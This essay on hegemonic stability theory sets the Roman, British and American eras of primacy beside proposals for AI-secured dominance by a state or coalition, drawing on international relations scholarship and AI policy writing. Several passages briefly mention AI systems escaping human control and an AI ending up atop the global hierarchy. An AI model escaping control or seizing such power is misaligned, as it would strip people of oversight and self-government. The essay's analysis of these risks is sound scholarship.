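# Hegemonic stability theory and the Roman, British and American eras of primacy as evidence about AI-secured dominance

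## What hegemony is and why it is compared with AI dominance

Hegemonic stability theory is the claim that an international order is most open and most stable when one state dominates it. That state, the hegemon, is strong enough to set and enforce the main rules among states that remain formally independent. Defenders usually point to Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945. Wider discussions often include Rome, since historians speak of a *Pax Romana*, or Roman peace, and later writers modelled the terms *Pax Britannica* and *Pax Americana* on it.

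Some people now hope, and others fear, that one state or group could use artificial intelligence to gain lasting dominance over everyone else. No such order has existed, so periods when one power was far stronger than its neighbours, such as the Roman, British and American eras, are the nearest thing to evidence about it.

### From leadership to rule over everyone

The usual terms for dominance by one power refer to very different amounts of control, and people arguing about AI tend to switch between them. The table lists the terms roughly from least control to most.

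| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unipolarity | A distribution of power with only one great power, whether or not it leads or sets rules | The world after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 |
| Hegemon | A state strong enough to set and enforce the main rules among formally independent states | The United States in the Western monetary system up to 1971 |
| Empire | Direct or indirect rule over other peoples, who lose control of their own government | British India |
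| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough to prevail over all others and to keep that position | None so far; a state whose AI-designed weapons could disarm every rival at once would have one |
| Singleton | A world order with one highest decision-maker, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy | None so far; a world government that no one could overthrow would be one |

Unipolarity only describes who has power. A lone great power that stayed out of other states' affairs and made no rules for them would not be a hegemon. A decisive strategic advantage is likewise a capability, not a form of government. Its holder could conquer everyone, or could forbid other states certain weapons and otherwise leave them alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" covers good and bad arrangements, since both a democratic world government and a world dictatorship would meet the definition.

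Here, "AI-secured dominance" means an order in which one state or group holds a decisive strategic advantage through its AI systems. It falls in the bottom two rows of the table, and all the historical examples are in the rows above.

Three more terms describe relations between a dominant power and other states. A public good is a benefit that no one can stop others from enjoying and that one person's use does not reduce. Sea lanes free of pirates are the standard example, because every merchant ship benefits, including those whose governments paid nothing. A club good is a benefit that many can share but that members can deny to outsiders. NATO's promise of mutual defence, for example, protects only its members. Balancing means arming or forming alliances to check a stronger state, as Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia did against Napoleon.

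### Where the theory came from

Hegemonic stability theory is about fifty years old and grew out of the collapse of the Bretton Woods monetary system. Under that system, which Western governments designed in 1944, countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised foreign governments gold for their dollars at a set price. The United States withdrew that promise in 1971, and countries soon abandoned the fixed rates. Many observers saw this as the beginning of the end of American primacy and wanted to know what would come after it.

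Charles Kindleberger was an economist who had helped plan American aid to Europe after the Second World War. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the depression of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. He thought the world needed "a stabilizer, one stabilizer", a phrase that *A Really Big Question*, a chapter on the history of international political economy, uses as its motto. He treated stability as a public good, which countries will undersupply unless one of them bears more than its share of the cost.

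Kindleberger thought of this leadership as a responsibility. The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner put more emphasis on self-interest. Both were realists, who explain world politics by the power and interests of states. Gilpin argued in 1975 that a liberal world economy needs a power to manage it, and that each successive dominant economy had shaped the system around its own interests. Krasner studied a century and a half of trade history and concluded in 1976 that trade is most likely to be open while a hegemon is rising. So the theory had a benevolent version and a self-interested one almost from the start, and they lead to quite different expectations about how a future dominant power would behave.

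Robert Keohane, who doubted the theory, named it in 1980, after it had already been developed. The name appeared in his paper "The Theory of Hegemonic Stability and Changes in International Economic Regimes, 1967–1977", cited in *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane 1982). A regime in this sense is a set of rules and expectations that governs some area of international life, such as money or oil. As the title indicates, Keohane was testing a claim about economic rules over a single decade. Using the theory to predict peace or decent government stretches it beyond that original subject.

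The evidence was also modest. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* lists three cases on which the theory's monetary version rests. Two were stable periods, the classical gold standard under Britain and Bretton Woods under the United States, and the third was the unstable interwar years, when no country was in charge. Rome is not included because Kindleberger looked back only two centuries. The theory seemed urgent because American power appeared to be declining, but according to *A Really Big Question*, it had shrunk much less in the 1970s than the theorists assumed. Many British scholars had suspected this and saw the debate as an American preoccupation with America's place in the world. Keohane later conceded part of the point, writing in *The old IPE and the new* (2009) that "implicit hegemonic assumptions" would continue to hamper the field until scholars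 from Brazil, India, China and other rising powers became more prominent in it.

### How dominant the three powers were

Hegemony is better measured by what each power could make others do, and over what area, than by its share of world output alone. As Keohane points out, China was the largest economic power for centuries before the industrial revolution, when economies depended on each other much less than they do now. Its size gave it great influence in East Asia but almost none in Europe. Rome's share of output is also very uncertain, because no count of the whole empire's population survives.

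Rome's dominance was the most complete of the three but also the most local. By the end of the first century BC, Rome held every shore of the Mediterranean, directly or through client kings, and no rival navy remained on that sea. It had something close to a decisive strategic advantage in this region and used it to govern, so in the table's terms it was much more an empire than a hegemon. Its power fell away quickly outside the region, and Han China was entirely out of reach. The Parthians, who ruled Persia and Mesopotamia, destroyed a Roman army at Carrhae in 53 BC, and they and their Persian successors kept Rome's eastern frontier near the Euphrates for most of the next six centuries.

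Britain's primacy was at sea and in finance. In 1889 the government adopted the rule that the Royal Navy should match the next two largest fleets combined, and London was the financial centre of the gold standard. But the British army was small beside those of France, Germany or Russia, and Britain had beaten Napoleon only as a member of coalitions.

The economic historian Patrick O'Brien objects that Britain was never a hegemon, and the definition gives his objection considerable support. Britain could open its own market to everyone's goods and impose treaties on weaker states, as it did on China after the Opium Wars. But it could not make the other large economies adopt free trade, and both Germany and the United States raised their tariffs in the last decades of the nineteenth century. A state that cannot get its peers to adopt its main rule is perhaps only a leader in some fields. If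 O'Brien is right, the theory loses one of its two successes and becomes a generalisation from the United States alone.

The American case is the strongest. Keohane compared the country after 1945 to "Gulliver among the Lilliputians", and *A Really Big Question* calls it a textbook case of hegemony. The war had wrecked industry in Europe and Japan but left American factories standing. The United States was also the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet test of 1949. But the Soviet army held Eastern Europe, and the communist states stayed largely outside the order that Washington built, so American hegemony covered perhaps half the world. The Soviet collapse in 1991 removed America's only military peer, but Russia inherited the Soviet nuclear arsenal and could still destroy American cities. Even without a peer, the United States did not control every country. It left Afghanistan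 in 2021 after twenty years of war, and the Taliban returned to power, although the Afghan economy was less than a thousandth the size of the American one.

None of the three hegemons, Rome, Britain or the United States, could have defeated all other powers combined. Rome came closest within the Mediterranean, and the United States perhaps came closest worldwide during its atomic monopoly, which lasted four years.

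### How AI entered the comparison

People who build AI have drawn the parallel themselves. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to advanced chips. The coalition would turn its lead into military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a widening circle of countries in exchange for their support, until its worst adversaries found it better to accept the bargain than to keep competing. He wrote that the result could, at best, be an "eternal 1991".

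The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, when Francis Fukuyama's argument that liberal democracy had won for good looked its most convincing. Amodei remarks in the same essay that this final triumph has not happened and that a second Cold War seems to be on its way, so AI would have to make the next 1991 "eternal". His bargain is also a club good in the sense defined above, because the benefits go to countries that support the coalition's strategy. He wrote that balancing carrot and stick would take "extraordinarily wise decisions".

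Amodei returned to the subject in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to American models at lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argued that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips. If China could get those chips, the world would be bipolar. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, in a "unipolar world". He thought it unclear whether that would last, but saw a chance that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make better ones. He used "unipolar" more loosely than political scientists do, since he meant a group of allies who hold one technology. In a footnote, he wrote that everyone should share in the scientific and medical benefits and that the aim is only to keep authoritarian states from military dominance.

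By January 2026 he sounded more pessimistic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he doubted whether humanity's social and political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to receive.

On 14 September 2026, while the leaders of most large AI companies were calling for a slowdown, US President Donald Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as Chitwood (2026) reported in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*. He added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to the text of the post in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump on AI*. He did not explain what the winner wins, which could be anything from markets to the power to give orders to everyone else.

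Some analysts do mean dominance in its most extreme sense. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine". On this view, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research. Progress then depends on how good the existing systems are, so the leader's advantage widens instead of shrinking. The leader uses its better systems to develop military technology, such as missile defences that cancel nuclear deterrence or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation. It can then neutralise its rivals with little loss to itself. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the political result in terms from international relations. A state with such an advantage could take the world from anarchy, where no authority stands above states, to hierarchy.

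Each step in this argument is open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and others who expect spies to wipe out any lead. But governments have a reason to race for dominance if they believe AI might secure it.

### Why the answer matters for the long-term future

Rendall and colleagues identify three risks in the AI race itself: a rival may get there first, the competition may set off a war, and competitors who cut corners on safety may lose control of the AI. A decisive lead for one actor could end the race, which is why dominance appeals to people who would not otherwise favour it. The leader would have time to slow down and test its systems, and it could stop everyone else's AI programmes by threat or by force, as the dominance doctrine expects.

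The drawback is that the winner's order might be permanent. Lock-in occurs when an institution or set of values becomes so firmly fixed that later generations cannot change it, and a power that could block every challenge to itself could bring this about. Humanity would survive, but how good that survival was would depend on the quality of the order, above all on whether the people living under it could govern themselves and correct the winner's mistakes. Over a long enough future, the quality of the order could matter nearly as much as survival itself.

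The history of hegemony is relevant to AI dominance only if people keep control of their AI systems and one group of people gets far ahead. If the systems escape control, an AI ends up at the top of the hierarchy, and Roman history provides little evidence about that outcome.

There are four competing positions on the questions where history might help. Defenders of hegemonic stability hold that a single dominant power keeps order and pays for public goods that no one else would supply. Critics of primacy argue that power without a counterweight leads to abuse, which provokes resistance. A third group holds that the outcome depends on strategic restraint, meaning whether a dominant state limits its own power so that weaker states accept its lead. Others doubt that past hegemons can be compared with AI dominance, because those hegemons needed the cooperation of soldiers, taxpayers and allies,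 and a power that ruled through AI might not.

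## The case that one dominant power keeps order

Defenders of hegemonic stability theory argue that an open world economy needs a state that can hold it together in a crisis, and that great powers are least likely to fight when one of them is far ahead of the rest. The economic claim comes from Kindleberger, who based it on the Great Depression.

### What was missing in 1931

In *The 1930s and the 1980s* (1988), Kindleberger traced how a crash on the New York stock exchange became a crisis for much of the world. The share boom that began in 1928 had pushed up American interest rates and cut off lending to countries such as Germany, Australia and Argentina. After the crash, New York banks stopped financing the brokers who bought imported raw materials. The prices of coffee, copper, rubber, silk and other imports fell by 10 to 25 percent, which badly hurt the countries that exported them. In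 June 1930 the United States raised its tariffs with the Smoot-Hawley Act, and more than forty countries retaliated. In May 1931 a new round of financial failures started in Austria and spread to Germany, Britain, Japan and back to the United States.

Inside a country, a central bank can act as a "lender of last resort", stopping a panic by lending to banks that have run short of cash. No one did this for whole countries in 1931. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tried to raise money for Austria but was too new and too small. The Bank of England said Britain was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France had the means, but in Kindleberger's view they had not yet recognized their responsibilities abroad.

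From this failure he drew a list of what a leader must do. The 1973 text, which *IR Folks from Times Past* (2012) quotes, names open markets, long-term lending and crisis lending. A longer version in MDWiki's *Charles P. Kindleberger* adds exchange rates and the coordination of policy. On the full list, the leader has to:

- keep its market fairly open to "distress goods", which producers elsewhere cannot sell;
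- lend abroad for the long term, and keep lending when the world economy slumps;
- keep exchange rates reasonably stable;
- get countries to coordinate their economic policies;
- lend to others in a financial crisis.

Most of these duties become harder for the leader to perform just when other countries need them. Buying foreign wheat, for example, is easy in a boom but very unpopular when the leader's own farmers are going bankrupt. This is why Kindleberger cared about a country's willingness to lead as well as its size, and why American wealth alone did not help in 1930.

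Several rich countries could share the work of leading, so the case for a single state is less obvious. Kindleberger's best answer was that a single state can act quickly. A lender of last resort may have to act within hours, and he thought the International Monetary Fund took too long to make decisions. Central banks set up a network in 1961 to lend one another their currencies at short notice. He called the network ideal, but it needed the banks with strong currencies to lead, and a single important bank could undermine it by holding back.

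Kindleberger acknowledged weaknesses in his case. Banks that expect a rescue take bigger risks, and the stabilizer gains considerable power because whoever pays for a rescue also chooses whom to save. He also conceded that advances in economics, as well as American leadership, might help explain the better record after 1945. The two explanations are hard to separate with only one great failure and one great success to compare. He may also have favoured the idea before he had the evidence. Meardon's *On Kindleberger and Hegemony* quotes a 1970 passage in which Kindleberger said his belief that nature abhors a vacuum of power came from "instinct, or political prejudice".

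### Victors and challengers

Gilpin extended the argument from the economy to the whole order among states. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he argued that a great war shows which state is strongest, and that the victor then sets the rules. Britain had the most influence over the rules after 1815, and the United States did after 1945. Other states mostly comply without further fighting because they know who won. Gilpin called this reputation for power "prestige", and it secures much of the compliance that police and courts secure inside a country.

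Gilpin accepted that the rules serve the victor. *A Really Big Question* summarises his view that rising states try to change the rules once they would gain more than they would lose by doing so. The order therefore holds only while the power behind it lasts, and Gilpin had a theory of why that power declines. But he also thought that a self-serving order could be good for others. By 1987 he was arguing that American hegemony had held back protectionism and contained financial crises, and he was gloomy about what would follow it.

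A. F. K. Organski, another political scientist, had already argued in his textbook *World Politics* (1958) that peace is more likely when one state is far stronger than the others. The weak states cannot hope to win a war, and the strong one does not need to fight because it already benefits from the existing order. This reversed the usual view that a balance of power keeps the peace because no state attacks an equal. Organski thought the danger came when a dissatisfied power had almost caught up, and he expected this challenger to start the war while it was still somewhat weaker.

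In this theory, a challenger's dissatisfaction matters as much as its strength. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war, while Germany's rise ended in one, and Organski's followers explain the difference by how content each was with the British order. An article in Russia in Global Affairs explains why the leader often cannot satisfy a discontented challenger with concessions. Each concession adds to the challenger's power and encourages it to ask for more, so the leader may come to believe that compromise will gradually lose it everything.

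Organski's theory rests on a narrow range of cases. Xinru Ma and David Kang point out in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024) that nearly all the cases researchers have analysed are European and date from after the 1820s, and that the rivalry between Britain and Germany is the most often studied.

### Why a wide lead might prevent war

By the 1990s the United States had no challenger, and most scholars expected that to change soon. Wohlforth (1999) disagreed, arguing in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that American primacy would last for decades and that it made the world more peaceful. Monteiro quotes the main steps of this argument in *Unrest Assured* before attacking it.

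Wohlforth started from the claim that states no longer competed for first place. Past great powers had fought over who would lead, but after 1991 no state could base its policy on beating the United States in a war or a long rivalry. The wide American lead also removed doubt about how smaller quarrels would end, because everyone could see that the side the United States backed would win.

An example based on James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model of war shows why doubt matters so much. Suppose two states both claim a province worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 5. If each believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, each expects 60 minus 5, or 55, from fighting. Together they want at least 110 out of a province worth 100, so no division will satisfy both. Now suppose both agree that the stronger state has a 95 percent chance of winning. It expects 90 from a war and the weaker state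 expects nothing, so neither has a reason to fight if a settlement gives the stronger state at least 90.

The weaker state may still gain very little from this peace. It gets between nothing and 10, depending on how much the stronger state concedes. A wide lead can therefore prevent war without making the settlement fair, and Wohlforth's argument concerns only the absence of war.

He also argued that the United States, as the leading power, actively maintained alliances and other security institutions that calmed local disputes and kept the other major powers from an arms race with one another. He thought weaker states would side with the leader as long as they stood to lose too much by opposing it.

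Monteiro challenged the claim that this produces peace. The count of wars he relied on needs separate treatment, but Wohlforth, whose theory he criticized, accepted part of his argument about its logic. In *Review of Unrest Assured* (2012), Wohlforth agreed that a lead in power cannot by itself explain why the other major powers fight each other so little. The leader must also choose to stay involved and provide security in the regions that matter most. Wohlforth also accepted that his theory had covered only conflict between major powers, which leaves out wars between a dominant state and a small one.

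### The public-goods argument in numbers

Whether a dominant state will keep paying for a public good depends on what it gets in return. Suppressing piracy, for example, might cost 100 and bring benefits worth 300 to all states combined. The world would be 200 better off, but each state would prefer that another state paid.

Suppose one state is so large that it receives 40 percent of the benefit. Its share is worth 120, so it comes out 20 ahead even if it pays the whole cost. It may resent that the others receive 180 for nothing, but it still does better by paying than by letting the pirates return. Much of this reasoning draws on the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which calls a group with such a member "privileged".

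Now suppose the largest state receives only 25 percent of the benefit. Its share is worth 75, so it will not spend 100 to provide the good. If no other state receives a larger share, no one pays, and they all go without a good worth three times its cost. Kindleberger saw the 1930s this way, except that he thought the United States was large enough to pay but did not realise it.

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that the argument assumes states cannot act together. For example, two states might each receive 25 percent of the benefit from a good that costs 100 and is worth 300 in total. If they split the cost, each pays 50, receives 75 and ends up 25 ahead. Neither is tempted to drop out, because each knows the good would disappear if it did. A small group can therefore replace a hegemon, and Snidal called hegemonic stability a special case of international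 cooperation. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, argues that this happened in the mid-1970s, when a group of great powers took over from the United States as the manager of the world economy.

Groups have their own problems, however, which get worse as they grow. If ten states each receive 10 percent of the benefit, or 30, any four of them could cover the cost by paying 25 each, for a gain of 5 each. The other six would gain 30 each and pay nothing, so nearly every state would prefer that others form the group. Hausken and Plumper (1997), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, treat this dispute over who joins the leaders as the central problem of shared leadership. They accept that several states can lead jointly but think a single provider spends less on bargaining. That supports Kindleberger's point about crises, when there may be no time to bargain.

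In the argument so far, the hegemon has paid for a good that also benefits the other states. But a state strong enough to provide the good may also be strong enough to charge for it. The hegemon that receives 40 percent of the benefit, for example, could collect a levy from all the other states together.

| | No levy | Levy of 120 | Levy of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegemon's net gain | 20 | 140 | 220 |
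| Other states' net gain | 180 | 60 | −20 |
| Net gain for the world | 200 | 200 | 200 |

With a levy of 120, the hegemon makes a large profit, but the others are still 60 better off than they would be with no order. With a levy of 200, they would be better off tolerating piracy. The seas are equally safe in every column and the total gain is the same, so an observer who looked only at the safety of the seas could not tell leadership from exploitation.

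The constraint that keeps the hegemon from moving to the right-hand column depends on how it makes the others pay. If it can exclude them from the benefit, it is selling a club good, and they will leave once the price exceeds 180. It cannot exclude anyone from a true public good, so any levy requires force or threats. The limit is then the cost of resisting, and if resistance would cost the others more than 20, they may pay the 200 and accept the loss.

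This is why the benevolent and self-interested versions of the theory can share the same arithmetic. It also helps explain Snidal's most surprising result, that a hegemon's decline can leave the world with more in total, more fairly divided. In the example, a hegemon that shrinks from 40 to 25 percent can no longer bear the cost alone. It needs a partner, and it may no longer be strong enough to collect 200 from anyone. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) supported Snidal's conclusion but found his argument for it unsound, so they offered a different model to support it.

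### Gowa's defence, and what survives

Other critics denied that the main benefit, free trade, was a public good. John Conybeare argued in 1984 that states can withhold free trade from a particular partner by using tariffs and quotas to keep out its goods. He added that a very large country has a special reason to prefer tariffs, because it buys so much that its tariff lowers the price foreign sellers receive and shifts part of the burden to them. A selfish hegemon should therefore tax trade, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

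Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that the critics had overstated their case. She compared the hegemon to a dominant firm. A firm that charges the highest price its customers will pay attracts competitors, so it may earn more in the long run by charging less, a strategy economists call limit pricing. A hegemon that exploits its trading partners likewise gives them a reason to find other markets. A hegemon may also give up little by choosing free trade. Gowa cites an estimate by Donald McCloskey that Britain gave up at most 4 percent of its national income by choosing free trade over the tariff that would have suited it best, and one by Douglas Irwin of about 0.5 percent in the very short run. Irwin found that Britain gained if its example led other countries to lower their tariffs.

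Gowa also defended the old assumptions because they captured real obstacles to trade. Each state's best policy depends on what the others do, and states often know too little about one another to be sure a bargain will hold. Small groups face these obstacles too, and the critics had been too quick to assume that such groups would overcome them. But her main complaint was that the theory ignored the politics of trade in a world without a government, where trade makes a partner richer and so able to buy more weapons.

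A lead in power helps a state trade openly. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, describe a security version of the theory in which a dominant state can open its markets and let others grow without risking its safety, because none of them is close enough in power to threaten it. A state with a near-equal rival has to consider who gains more from each exchange, and it may refuse a deal that would benefit both.

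David Lake reviewed the debate in 1993, as it was winding down. He wanted to keep the insight that an open world economy rests on political foundations, even though the simple version of the theory had failed. Tests on trade and money had found hegemony neither necessary nor sufficient for stability. The theory survives as a more limited claim that one large state can provide common benefits more quickly than a group, with less bargaining and sometimes at a profit to itself. Such a state can also be more relaxed about the growth of others. This does not establish how much it will demand from them in return.

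### The same case for a lead in AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument of this kind about AI in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. Amadori and colleagues quote him at length. He presented a strong version of the dominance doctrine, in which a lead of only a few months could be decisive and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He warned that China would be a formidable competitor, so the United States and its allies could not take victory for granted.

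Aschenbrenner proposed that once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China and other adversaries a deal rather than attack them. They would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in their affairs. This extends Wohlforth's reasoning, since adversaries who know they cannot win have strong reason to settle. In the table's terms, Aschenbrenner hoped for a levy that still left the others better off. But the United States would be making its promise just as it became able to break it without penalty.

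If Organski is right that a wide gap in power brings peace and near-equality brings danger, the worst time is before the gap has opened. A state that expects to fall behind for good has a reason to act while it still can, whereas in the usual account the threat comes from a rising challenger. Aschenbrenner recognized this risk and wanted to offer the deal early, partly to prevent a last-ditch attempt at sabotage.

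Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May, makes a more modest proposal. It estimates that American systems are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly by controlling advanced chips. The paper cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. According to Anthropic, Chinese companies keep up by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and copying American models through distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). Closing these routes would widen the gap.

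The paper's first argument for such a lead is close to Gilpin's. Whoever builds the most capable systems will shape the rules for their use, and Anthropic thinks democratically elected governments should have that role. It points to the Chinese government's use of AI for censorship, for hacking and for surveillance in Xinjiang. Readers may accept this argument, but Anthropic sells AI and would benefit if governments held back its Chinese competitors.

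A lead should also leave more room for safety work, partly because governments hesitate to regulate their own companies in a close race. A country that is 18 months ahead can spend six months on testing and still be a year ahead, while a country with a three-month lead would fall behind. This may be the closest parallel to Kindleberger's leader, who can carry a burden for everyone because it has resources to spare. But the lead belongs to a country, and the race is partly between companies. In the paper's favourable scenario, a small number of American laboratories share the frontier and would still compete with each other. The American lead also keeps growing in that scenario, which suggests that no one has used much of it to slow down.

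The remaining argument is that a dominant power can bargain from strength. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and believes they will go best while the United States has a large advantage. The early nuclear age gives this only limited support. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. The two countries signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up. A lead gives the stronger side more to offer, but it can also convince the weaker side that any agreement would keep it permanently behind.

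The paper rejects the idea that someone will win for good. It warns that calling the competition a race falsely implies a finish line, when the contest will continue over adoption, exports and political stability as well as model quality. In the vocabulary of dominance, Anthropic is asking for a hegemon with allies, while Aschenbrenner was describing a decisive strategic advantage. That difference may be hard to maintain, because the same paper expects an advantage in chips to compound into better research methods and then into "a durable lead in AI itself". If that happens, the contest could in effect have a finish line, a point after which rivals cannot catch up.

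A lead in quality may also matter less than either argument assumes. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a critic of Wohlforth and his co-author Stephen Brooks argues that a country needs only a sufficient amount of "good enough" technology to influence major international decisions, and doubts that America's technological lead would decide a war with China. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, since in its unfavourable scenario cheap, slightly inferior Chinese systems spread through much of the world.

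In September 2026, four months after that paper, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. The May paper treats cooperation with China mainly as something a large lead makes easier, whereas under pacing, competitors would share the burden of caution. Sharing that burden is Snidal's alternative to a hegemon, and it has the same weakness as the group of ten small states, because each participant would gain most if the others slowed down and it did not.

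## The case that dominance breeds abuse and resistance

Critics of primacy doubt Wohlforth's expectation that weaker states would see that they could not beat the United States and stop trying. They also doubt that the leader will behave well once no one can stop it. Their case combines three arguments that people often conflate: a state without a counterweight misuses its power, other states arm or ally against it, and a world with a single great power has its own kind of war. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, a dominant state might behave badly for a century and never face an alliance.

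### Power without a counterweight

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, warned in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that states may misuse unchecked power. The founders of the United States distrusted such power at home, and he saw no reason to think it safer between countries. A powerful state may sincerely act for peace and justice, he wrote, but it defines those words to suit itself, and other countries may want something else.

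Waltz also explained that power is misused when a state has no strong rival whose response it must consider, because domestic pressures then take over. His example was NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe. President Clinton gave major speeches on it in Milwaukee, Cleveland and Detroit, cities with many voters of East European descent, and American arms makers lobbied for it because new members would have to buy modern weapons. Waltz warned that expansion would weaken Russia's democrats and push Russia towards China, and he thought NATO had hardly considered its defeated adversary.

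Russia and China did move closer together, but NATO's expansion is a doubtful example of abuse, since the Polish and Czech leaders Lech Walesa and Vaclav Havel were pressing to join. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 fits the argument better. The United States attacked without UN Security Council approval, to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have, and no other state could stop it.

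Still, a counterweight does not reliably prevent abuse. Waltz pointed out that the superpowers constrained each other during the Cold War, but each did much as it liked in its own sphere. The CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president in 1954, and Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956. Rivalry even gave them reasons to intervene, because each feared that a wayward ally would join the other side. The American war in Vietnam, which grew out of that fear, killed far more people than the invasion of Iraq and the fighting that followed. Losing a rival clearly changes which abuses a great power commits, but it is much harder to show that the power commits more of them.

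### Why a kind master is still a master

Waltz's argument depends on what dominant states do. Philosophers in the republican tradition object to dominance even if the dominant state never does anything wrong.

The standard example in republican political theory is a slave whose kind master never gives him an order he dislikes. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that this slave is still unfree, because he lives as he pleases only while the master allows it. He has to watch the master's moods and stay in his favour, and he has no recourse if the master changes his mind. A common view defines freedom as the absence of interference, which would make the slave free. Pettit instead defined it as non-domination, which means that no one has the power to interfere in your life at will.

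In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett identified three conditions for domination: the weaker party depends on the relationship, so that leaving would harm it; the other party has more power; and no effective rules control how that power is used. Each condition comes in degrees, so a small state next to a large one is dominated less if it has other trading partners, or if courts and treaties actually bind its neighbour. A decisive strategic advantage would push all three conditions close to their maximum, because weaker parties would have nowhere else to go and no means of resistance, and nobody could enforce any rule against the holder.

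If the hegemon in the earlier piracy example could start collecting 200 from the other states tomorrow, they are already living at its mercy. On Pettit's view, that is a wrong in itself, even if the hegemon seems purely benevolent because it suppresses piracy and charges nothing for it.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer answered with the example of a gentle giant who could enslave all his neighbours but prefers to keep to himself. Kramer thought the neighbours lose freedom only to the extent that the giant is likely to interfere, which is hardly at all. If so, domination is just a risk of future harm. Pettit's side replies that the neighbours' safety still depends on the giant's goodwill, and that this dependence is what they object to.

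The disagreement matters less for an order that might last a very long time, because it would have many rulers. If each new ruler has a 5 percent chance of being a tyrant, the chance of at least one tyrant in twenty successions is about 64 percent. Someone who cares only about risk would then have nearly as much reason to object as a republican would.

### Why the alliance against America never formed

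Waltz thought governments reason in much the same way. Even if a dominant power acts with restraint, weaker states will worry about what it will do later, so some will balance against it, as European states did against Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler.

Christopher Layne applied the idea to the United States in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), predicting that new great powers would end unipolarity between 2000 and 2010. He argued that a leader's advantage shrinks because economies grow at different rates, and that states with the means to become great powers come under pressure to do so because they cannot trust the leader with their security. He cited two precedents, France in the 1660s and Britain in the 1860s, and in both cases new great powers emerged within about fifty years. He thought Germany and Japan were the most likely to emerge next.

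In 2010 Germany and Japan were still American allies, and no military alliance had formed against the United States. China has since become far stronger, and Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, describes the present as post-unipolar. Layne may therefore prove right about the outcome but wrong about the date and the country. Waltz more carefully wrote that a balance would return but that theory could not predict when, so almost no evidence could count against his prediction.

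Wohlforth explained the missing alliance by arguing that balancing stops working once the leader is far enough ahead. Suppose the leader has 50 percent of the world's military power and four other states have 15, 15, 10 and 10. All four must join just to match it, and whichever moves first risks facing the leader alone. If the leader has only 30 percent and three others have 25, 25 and 20, any two of them can outweigh it. Most of the European examples resemble the second case.

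Geography made the alliance even less likely. The continental powers on Waltz's list had neighbours who feared invasion, while the United States is an ocean away from the other major powers. If China arms against America, it alarms India and Japan first. Waltz himself quoted a European diplomat who said Europeans could accept American leadership but not leadership by one of their own.

After the Iraq war, Robert Pape and T. V. Paul suggested that states were resisting the leading power through "soft balancing", which is less obvious than building up their armies. They use diplomacy, trade and international institutions to make the leader's policies slower and more expensive. In early 2003, for example, France, Germany and Russia opposed a Security Council resolution authorising the invasion, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from its territory.

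Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks objected that this was ordinary politics. Each government had other reasons to oppose the war, including hostile voters, and states often disagree with the United States without trying to limit its power. If every refusal counts as balancing, no evidence could show that balancing is absent. They have a point, and the war went ahead anyway. But the refusals did cost the United States money. Allies had paid most of the bill for the 1991 Gulf War, and they paid for very little of this one. Such refusals would not affect a leader that needed neither its allies' money nor their territory.

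### How a great power ends up fighting weak states

Nuno Monteiro accepted that a unipolar world has no wars between great powers, since it has only one, and he studied the other kinds of war. He divided the remaining states into major powers, which can deter even the leader from attacking them, and minor powers, which cannot. The major powers include all the other states with nuclear weapons, from China down to North Korea. Japan is a minor power by this definition despite its wealth and large population, as is the small Pacific island of Niue.

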